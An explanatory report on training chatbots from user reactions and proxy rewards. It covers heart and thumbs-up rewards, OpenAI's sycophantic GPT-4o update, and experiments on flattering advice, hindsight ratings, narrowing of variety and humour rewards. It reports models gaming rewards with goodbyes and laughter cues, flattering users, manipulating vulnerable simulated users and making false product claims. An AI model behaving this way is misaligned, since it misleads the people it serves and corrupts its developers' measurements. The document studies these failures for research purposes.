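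The biggest visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it did little to reward the policy for becoming more accurate.

### Why farewells earned hearts

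People often gave a heart to close a conversation that had gone well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Most of these hearts were presumably for the earlier conversation. The policy could not change that conversation during training, but it could add a farewell to any response.

In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive model said goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues found this behaviour most often when the prompt was unclear or contained no instruction.

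Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of those questions were filler, such as offers of further help, and users may not have missed them. Others had a purpose, as when a user said their day was going badly and the baseline asked what was on their mind. The response with the higher heart score pleasantly offered encouragement and a list of resources but didn't ask about the problem.

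Farewells account for little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" still got twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify. Some users may really prefer a cheerful chatbot, and for them the change was an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also trained on users' reactions, with worse results. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

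The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including adjustments to memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user reactions probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because they can favour agreeable answers.

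When training uses a weighted sum of two rewards, changing the weights can change which answer it favours. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. The primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points above the frank one. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the thumbs reward, the frank answer scores 0.22 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher, so training favours flattery even though the primary reward's scores haven't changed.

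OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a comparison model without the thumbs reward. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) similarly reported that teams that examined the update concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

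Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups of users, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees said these users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers were less happy, although the two accounts differ on how clearly they warned the company. OpenAI wrote that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test, which might have settled the question. The company released the model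 because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost immediately after the release. They may have had different tastes from the people in the A/B tests. Repetition may also have mattered, as it did with the goblins, because compliments that please at first can become irritating. The repetition explanation fits OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

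### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not explain how. It was still tracking whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product.

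OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more specific remedy, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

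These are large improvements, and the live figures suggest that they extended beyond the test conversations. But OpenAI achieved them by adding another proxy reward, which depends on someone's definition of sycophancy. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for both the reward and the results, the figures would also omit any flattery that the method did not detect.

Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company therefore had a commercial reason to move back towards what people liked in the moment.

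### Is satisfaction the right target?

The GPT-4o episode may have happened because thumbs-up reactions were a poor measure of what users enjoyed. A harder possibility is that people do enjoy flattery, and that it leaves them or others worse off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

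Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

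The researchers also used 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. Of the responses that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised the action, 47% endorsed it. In the 2025 version of the study, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,400 descriptions, so it explicitly endorsed perhaps a tenth of all 6,560. When Cheng and colleagues counted the unclear responses in other ways, models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

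They then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a written conflict and read either an endorsing or a critical response. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half.

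According to The Decoder's summary of the published results, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, participants who got the endorsing responses were 25% more convinced they were right in the live chats and 43 to 62% more convinced in the written scenarios. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

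Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing responses 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that model again. They also trusted it more, and they described both kinds of model as objective equally often. A developer who relied on these users' ratings or their willingness to return would therefore have trained the model that made them less likely to apologise.

Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, that making the model's tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference to the results. Removing the exclamation marks and compliments from a chatbot could therefore leave most of the problem in place.

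The experiments had no neutral condition and compared the endorsing model only with one that took the opposite side. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical responses making people feel guilty, and people may have been marking down the criticism more than rewarding the flattery. The researchers also could not know who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured immediate effects, mostly stated intentions, and all the participants were English speakers in the United States.

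Sycophancy also predates thumbs-up rewards. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dates from November 2024, months before the April update. The Anthropic researchers whose work O'Brien quotes had suggested in 2024 that human preference judgements were partly responsible. If so, annotators and users both like agreement, and replacing annotators with users will not remove sycophancy.

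Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or script personal decisions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such responses.

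These ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give feedback. They also don't show that people liked the risky element itself. Some users later expressed regret about sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, because the words didn't feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

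Those two explanations lead to different conclusions about satisfaction as a goal. If people later regret what they liked at first, the developer has measured satisfaction too early, and a later judgement would be a better target. If they never regret it, overruling them means deciding on their behalf what is good for them. With apologies, the person who misses out on one isn't the user. A user could be permanently happy with advice that led them to deny a friend a fair hearing, and no measure of user satisfaction, however late, would include the harm to the friend.

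Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on reactions from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An A/B test that compares average ratings would probably show such a model as a slight improvement.

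### Judging advice after its consequences

*RLHS*, which proves that evaluators choose better when they see more of the consequences, also turns this idea into a training method. In its main experiment, a shopping assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't and has to ask. If the assistant falsely says that a television has the 8K resolution a customer needs, the customer may buy it and leave a good rating before discovering the error.

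With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the chat. *RLHS* delays the rating until a language model has simulated the customer's decision and revealed whether the product met the requirement. The simulation can contain mistakes without encouraging deception, as long as the assistant's claims don't influence it. For example, claiming that a television has 8K resolution makes a customer more hopeful but doesn't change the simulated television's resolution.

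The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B with each kind of feedback and tested both with people. The test used ten shopping scenarios, and participants rated the assistant twice, once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest available price.

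| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two assistants almost identical immediate ratings, so those ratings could not show that one was much worse. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight training barely lowered immediate satisfaction, which suggests that an assistant could be both honest and pleasant to talk to in this setting. It also raised accuracy on an unrelated set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

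Shopping for a known feature is an unusually favourable case for this method. The requirement was fixed in advance, the outcome was a simple fact, and participants learned it within minutes without spending their own money. *RLHS* acknowledges that one simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. If a user asked how to apologise to their sister after a quarrel, for example, a developer would need to simulate both her reaction and how a family dinner goes the next month. A language model that tends to take the user's side might well simulate a sister who also sides with the user.

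Developers could avoid simulation by waiting for real later signals, of which return visits are the easiest to collect, but rewarding return visits may favour flattery just as rewarding a thumbs-up does. Users of the flattering GPT-4o came back more often during the A/B test, and participants in the advice experiments intended to return to the model that endorsed them. Hindsight training worked because participants changed their ratings after learning that the product was wrong, not because of the extra delay, and someone who never learns that the advice was bad can return for years.

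Return visits are also hard to connect to particular answers. If an improvement raised the share of users who return the following week from 50% to 51%, an A/B test would need about 39,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could run such a test to compare two models, but return visits are far too coarse for scoring individual responses, since one user may have read fifty of them before deciding whether to return. Han and colleagues similarly warned that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

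A second rating from the same user, like those Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected with their browser extension, would carry more information than a return visit. But users would have to give it after finding out how things went, and many wouldn't bother.

### Failures that users notice first

User signals still have value because users can discover problems that annotators can't, such as a recipe that failed or a program that crashed on the user's computer. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Failures were also easier to detect than successes in the chat logs described earlier. Users brought the GPT-4o problem to public attention within days, after the automatic evaluations had missed it.

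Negative reactions are also biased, because a user may dislike an accurate diagnosis or a justified refusal. Meta's reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals because people rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A policy trained to avoid every thumbs-down will also learn to avoid giving bad news. Developers can instead investigate thumbs-downs to distinguish bad responses from good ones that users disliked.

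Meta's moderate model is the best evidence that a small amount of training on reactions can be worthwhile. It gained hearts and lost only a little helpfulness, and the researchers who read its responses found none of the aggressive model's repetitive goodbyes. A company that cares about warmth could reasonably choose it. However, its use of "bye" had almost tripled and its follow-up questions had halved, so it had started to change in the same direction as the aggressive model. The researchers also looked for visible reward hacking, and flattery about a user's business plan is much harder to spot than a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

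The heart reward model may be safer as a check on new models than as a training target. Han and colleagues recommend using it to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A high score alone would then not be enough to justify a release, whereas OpenAI made the mistake of treating good A/B results as sufficient.

For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, like the gating described earlier. That should stop the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, because the helpfulness reward model would give that reply a low score. It would do less to prevent flattery, since the annotators whose choices trained that reward model may also enjoy being agreed with.

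## What happens to qualities that no reward measures?

Meta rewarded hearts, helpfulness and safety. None of these rewards directly counted follow-up questions, and the number of questions halved. Training can reduce any quality that the rewards leave out if reducing it improves the policy's scores on the qualities they measure.

### When qualities compete for a limited resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world on the person's behalf. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them draw on a limited resource. The robot's proxy reward includes some of these attributes and omits at least one.

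"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a robot with limited resources whose proxy reward omits some of the attributes a person values. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy reward, so the robot would not have finished optimising.

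For example, suppose an answer about a medicine has room for ten sentences, x on benefits and y on side effects. The answer's value to the patient is √x + √y, so each extra sentence on a subject adds less than the one before, but the reward measures only x.

| Sentences on benefits (x, the reward) | Sentences on side effects (y) | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
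| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split between benefits and side effects gives the highest satisfaction, 4.47, while covering only benefits gives 3.16. If the policy starts with one sentence on benefits, its answers get better and then worse as the reward keeps rising. Over-optimisation curves have the same shape, but this reward has no errors to exploit. It measures coverage of benefits perfectly and doesn't measure coverage of side effects. Cutting the last remaining sentence on side effects lowers the patient's satisfaction by 0.84, more than cutting the previous four combined (0.47).

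The loss in this example is limited because an answer can't have fewer than zero sentences on side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that optimisation eventually pushes total value below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains in one attribute can't make up for losses in another indefinitely. More precisely, the second condition is that, for every level of value, the achievable states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. This condition would fail if value were x + y, with a total of ten units to share, because x could rise by as much as y fell and the total would stay at 10.

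Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

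The designers in this example leave out community well-being, which is very hard to measure. Real designers probably also leave out qualities that are hard to measure, so the qualities most at risk are also the ones whose decline is hardest to notice.

### Why language models may lose less

The theorem describes a robot that optimises fully, and language model training usually stops well short of that. The policy also starts from human text, whose writers have already balanced many qualities that no reward measures, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. In the medicine example, moving from five sentences on each subject to six and four lowers the value by only 0.02. A policy that starts near a good balance can therefore change a little and lose almost no value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as support for limiting how much an agent changes, and for letting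 people revise the proxy as they go.

A KL penalty can only preserve what the starting model already does well, however, and some developers leave it out.

The theorem also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something useful. Many qualities of text don't compete this way. A writer who thinks an argument through may make it both clearer and more accurate, so a reward for clarity could improve accuracy too.

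*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that differ in how well they meet one user's stated needs. Reward models given no information about the user still chose the better response 70–75% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. A judge given the user's criteria scored 98–99%. The proposed explanation is that personal criteria partly overlap with general ones, such as clear structure. This is some evidence that a general reward can improve part of what it doesn't explicitly measure. But the test used existing responses, and an overlap found there can disappear under optimisation, as happened when longer answers stopped being better ones.

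### Why some goals resist specification

Developers can add missing qualities to the reward, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that there will always be gaps, and that they are not merely the result of poor engineering. It compares rewards to contracts, which also cannot cover every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract with shared norms about what is acceptable, and a model would need some way to do the same.

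*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long. A reward that doesn't depend on the user has to give that answer the same score for both.

User satisfaction can also depend on context that the user didn't mention. Someone who asks for a polite email declining a job may hope to apply to the same company next year. The best email would leave that possibility open, but neither the policy nor the judge has any information about the user's plans.

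A reward trained on average ratings doesn't measure how much readers disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each response or pair of responses to open-ended requests, and some pairs divided them almost evenly. If half the readers give a poem 5 and the other half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as for a poem that everyone finds passable.

Some qualities, such as variety, belong to a set of responses. If thirty pupils ask a chatbot for the first line of a story, each may like the line they get, but their teacher may read nearly the same line thirty times. A reward that scores each response separately doesn't measure this repetition, as with OpenAI's goblins.

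Other qualities become apparent only later. A student may find an explanation clear on Monday but be unable to use it in Friday's exam, and flattering advice can please someone before it damages a friendship.

Finally, a checklist that scores each part of a text may miss the quality of the whole. A detective story can have a vivid setting, a plausible suspect and a surprising ending, and still be dull. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics help LLM judges agree with experts. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but on creative writing the average was 58% with or without them. A better rubric might have helped with creative writing, but the difference suggests that experts' criteria for a good report are easier to write down than their reasons for liking a story.

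A research report can also be better or worse than its parts suggest. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and covered plenty of related material, but only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Judging writing when neither response has errors

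Developers might hope that a reward model trained on preferences would learn these qualities without anyone defining them. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark from ByteDance and the open research community M-A-P. Its 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, cover 51 kinds of writing.

Twenty language models wrote the responses. An automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, so a reward model couldn't do well just by spotting mistakes. Trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses were similar in length.

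| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest score in either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the classifiers scored 52.7%. The paper's summary contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the English score of the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and another generative model scored 50.3%. So writing out reasoning before judging is not enough to make a reward model good at this task. LLM judges with extra reasoning also had no consistent advantage over those without it.

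In the classifier results, the English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical to the first decimal place in all eight genres, so at least one row is probably wrong. Leaving out one of them would raise the classifiers' average only to 53.5%, so the main conclusion still holds. AceMath was also built for mathematics, which makes it a weak test of how well reward models judge writing.

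The matching for length was also loose. In English, the lengths of preferred responses varied about three times as much as those of rejected ones. Some of the large swings between genres may be noise. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8%, which would be 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. The averages also leave out real differences between models. The best classifier scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above what guessing would produce.

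Newer judges have not clearly improved on these results. Chen and colleagues used a sample of WritingPreferenceBench for their creative writing test, on which GPT-5.2 scored 53% and Kimi-K2.6 scored 56% without a rubric. The best score was 64%, from the smaller Qwen3-32B when it reasoned first. Swapping the order of the responses changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 79% of the pairs and Kimi-K2.6's on 11%.

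Other benchmarks give more encouraging results. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that its own generative reward model agreed with creative writing preferences 80.7% of the time, and the best classifiers about 78%. Results depend heavily on which texts the judge compares. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method in which a language model scores stories. The method picked the preferred story 94% of the time when models had written both, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one of them.

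The wording of the question can also matter. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small models to compare a story with a copy whose words were in random order. One model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which text was "more creative", but passed the same test when asked which was better.

If a reward model picks the more creative response only slightly more often than chance, training against it does little to make the policy more creative. Creativity is then effectively unmeasured, like the side effects in the medicine example, even if the developer believes the reward includes it.

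### Do language models all give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues also measured the variety of model responses. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 language models on 100 of them, generating 50 responses per model for each request. They converted the responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them by cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1.

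In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for the reported pairs. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Using several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

The study's baseline was the similarity between responses to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline exaggerates the problem, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of these pairs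 exceeded 0.8.

Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, so the models could produce other metaphors but rarely did.

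No one knows whether people would do better on the same requests, because neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. The river is an old metaphor for time, and people might favour it too.

### How a preference for the familiar reduces variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that annotators contribute to the loss of variety through typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They modelled the reward for a response y as:

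r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under the pretrained model, and α measures the bias. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the more predictable one tended to have a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of predictability and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both clearly above zero. However, equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. If predictable answers were also easier to follow, part of the estimate would reflect a sensible preference for clarity.

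A KL penalty doesn't remove the effect. With penalty weight β, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to:

π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful responses, the second factor is the same, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Take four equally good jokes about coffee, which the pretrained model tells 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 64, 27, 8 and 1%. The fourth joke almost disappears, although nobody thinks it is worse than the others. (The estimates of α from HelpSteer can't be used directly here, because they are based on the average log-probability per token.)

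Small errors in the reward can also reduce variety by making one joke much more likely than others that are just as good. A stronger penalty weakens both effects, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Typicality bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the narrowing happens before the model sees any preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at each stage of training. They measured each token's surprisal, or how unexpected it was, under an unrelated pretrained model. After supervised fine-tuning, surprisal was 25% lower for Zephyr's stories and 9% lower for OLMo-2's. After preference training, the reductions were 24% and 7%, so that stage added nothing on this measure. However, the stories did become more predictable after preference training when scored by each family's own trained model. These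 measurements show how predictable each story was, not how much the stories resembled each other.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes models' lack of variety to instruction tuning. When a prompt called for an even spread across several options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct outputs that are too varied or not varied enough.

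Models can still produce much of the lost variety after training. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts ask the model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary requests, 2.93 with a plain request for a list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so most of the gain came from asking for several jokes at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities worked about as well as just asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

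## Why is humour hard to reward?

A developer who wants a funnier model needs a reward that is higher for funnier responses, but no program can measure amusement directly. Researchers have instead scored whether a response looks like a joke, whether it is surprising, whether a simulated listener would laugh, and whether a language model prefers it to another joke. The model being trained can raise any of these scores without becoming funnier. Reward models trained on an audience's ratings do better, but often only for that audience.

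### Detecting jokes

In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a way for users to choose how much weight a model gives to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their humour reward was an existing classifier trained on a joke dataset to distinguish jokes from other text. Its F1 score was 0.95, where 1 would mean it found every joke and never mistook other text for a joke.

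Recognising a joke is different from judging how funny it is. A brilliant joke and a feeble one have the same label in a joke detector's training data, so the detector doesn't learn to score the brilliant one higher. A policy that maximises this reward learns to write text with the recognisable features of a joke, such as a question followed by a punchline. It may also lose reward for a dry remark that would make someone laugh but doesn't look like a joke.

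On one set of prompts, the method raised the classifier's average humour score from −0.83 to 2.03, so the new responses scored as much more joke-like. GPT-4 also compared the responses for humour, but the reported win rate averages humour with helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper's subject was how to combine objectives, though, and a joke detector is adequate for testing that.

For the competition *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 annotate each of 10,000 short texts. The competing systems were good at detecting humour but had more difficulty predicting whether a text's ratings would vary widely. A developer would need that prediction to know which jokes are risky to tell a stranger.

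### Rewarding surprise

Many theories of humour hold that a joke sets up an expectation and then breaks it in a way that makes sense. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to turn this idea into a reward for training a model to be good-humoured while working on something else. The policy and a second model, its partner, shared an office task such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. On some turns the partner teased the policy, made a joke, complained or pointed out something odd. Larson instructed the policy to reply naturally in one or two sentences, without asking it to be funny.

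The surprise reward compared the policy's reply with two predicted replies, one ordinary and one with a twist. A program converted all three into embeddings and measured the distances between them. To pass, the policy's reply had to be far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. If the partner complains that the label maker has printed "staples" on every box, the ordinary prediction might be an offer to reprint the labels, and the twist might be that the office will never run out of staples again.

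Larson tested this reward on 50 witty replies and on 50 real replies with their words in random order. It rejected most of the witty replies, passing only 12, and it passed 13 of the shuffled ones. Nonsense, like wit, is far from an ordinary reply, and embeddings of this kind may depend more on which words a text contains than on their order.

Larson then added a fluency score, based on the probability a chat model assigns to the text. This separated the shuffled replies from the real ones perfectly. But the combined reward also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so Larson did not use it for training. This problem may be hard to avoid, because witty replies are themselves somewhat improbable, so a filter against improbable text will tend to remove some of them.

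### Rewarding predicted laughter

For training, Larson used a reward based on an audience model, GLM-4.5-Air, which continues the conversation as the other participant. The reward depends on the probability that its next message begins with laughter. If L is the natural logarithm of that probability, the humour score of a reply is:

max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

A reply scores 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if its probability is one in 100 million or less. In an early evaluation, the average L, the natural log of the probability of laughter, was about −14.3, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million. The score therefore depends on ratios between tiny probabilities, and a small cue can multiply them many times.

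One such cue was laughter in the policy's reply. Adding "Haha!" to the end raised L by 6.36 nats on average, which made laughter about 580 times as likely. Adding a laughing emoji raised L by 5.75 nats. A policy could therefore earn a high humour score by adding laughter to its replies.

The partner's laughter also raised the score. Larson scored the same conversations with and without it, and found that a laugh from the partner added about 0.10 to the score of the policy's next reply. The partner may have laughed because an earlier reply was funny, but the bonus went to the next one, whatever it contained. In the training data, the partner's laughter was the strongest observed predictor of differences in humour score between conversations in the same group. GRPO learns from those differences, so it would have reinforced some replies because of something the partner wrote.

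Larson's first countermeasure removed laughter from the policy's messages before the audience model read them, but left the partner's laughter in place. The revised version removed it from both speakers' messages, and Larson tested this version with 14 laughter cues. Eight of them, including "lol", "heh" and "Haha!", had added between 5.3 and 7.5 nats but now added almost nothing. The filter did not recognise "xD" or three of the emoji, which still added between 4.4 and 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" still added 2.06.

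A filter like this can also remove something valuable. People often laugh along with each other in a good-humoured conversation, and Larson did not test whether users enjoy replies with a "haha" more than replies without one.

Larson planted all these cues to test the reward. There is no evidence that the policy discovered them, unlike the policies that learned to say goodbye for hearts or to repeat a conversation for an LLM judge. In roughly 150,000 of the policy's replies, the most common of the four unrecognised cues appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies. But each training run lasted only 200 steps, and a longer run might have produced and reinforced them.

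### What the training improved

Larson trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO in three successive runs. The reward combined the humour score with rewards for staying on topic and not repeating earlier replies, and with penalties for formatting faults. A different formula scored each conversation in the evaluation:

C = F · (1 − S) · (1 + 0.5T) · B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures self-repetition, and T is the average humour score. B is 1 if every reply passes the formatting checks and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much each trained model improved on the original.

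| Run | Weight on humour in training | Change in combined score | Change in humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +0.0593 | almost none |
| Second | 0.6 | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |

Before the second and third runs, Larson set a target of 0.015 for the humour score. The third run missed it, although it used the revised filter and had more trainable parameters. Two repeat evaluations with new conversations gave humour gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target.

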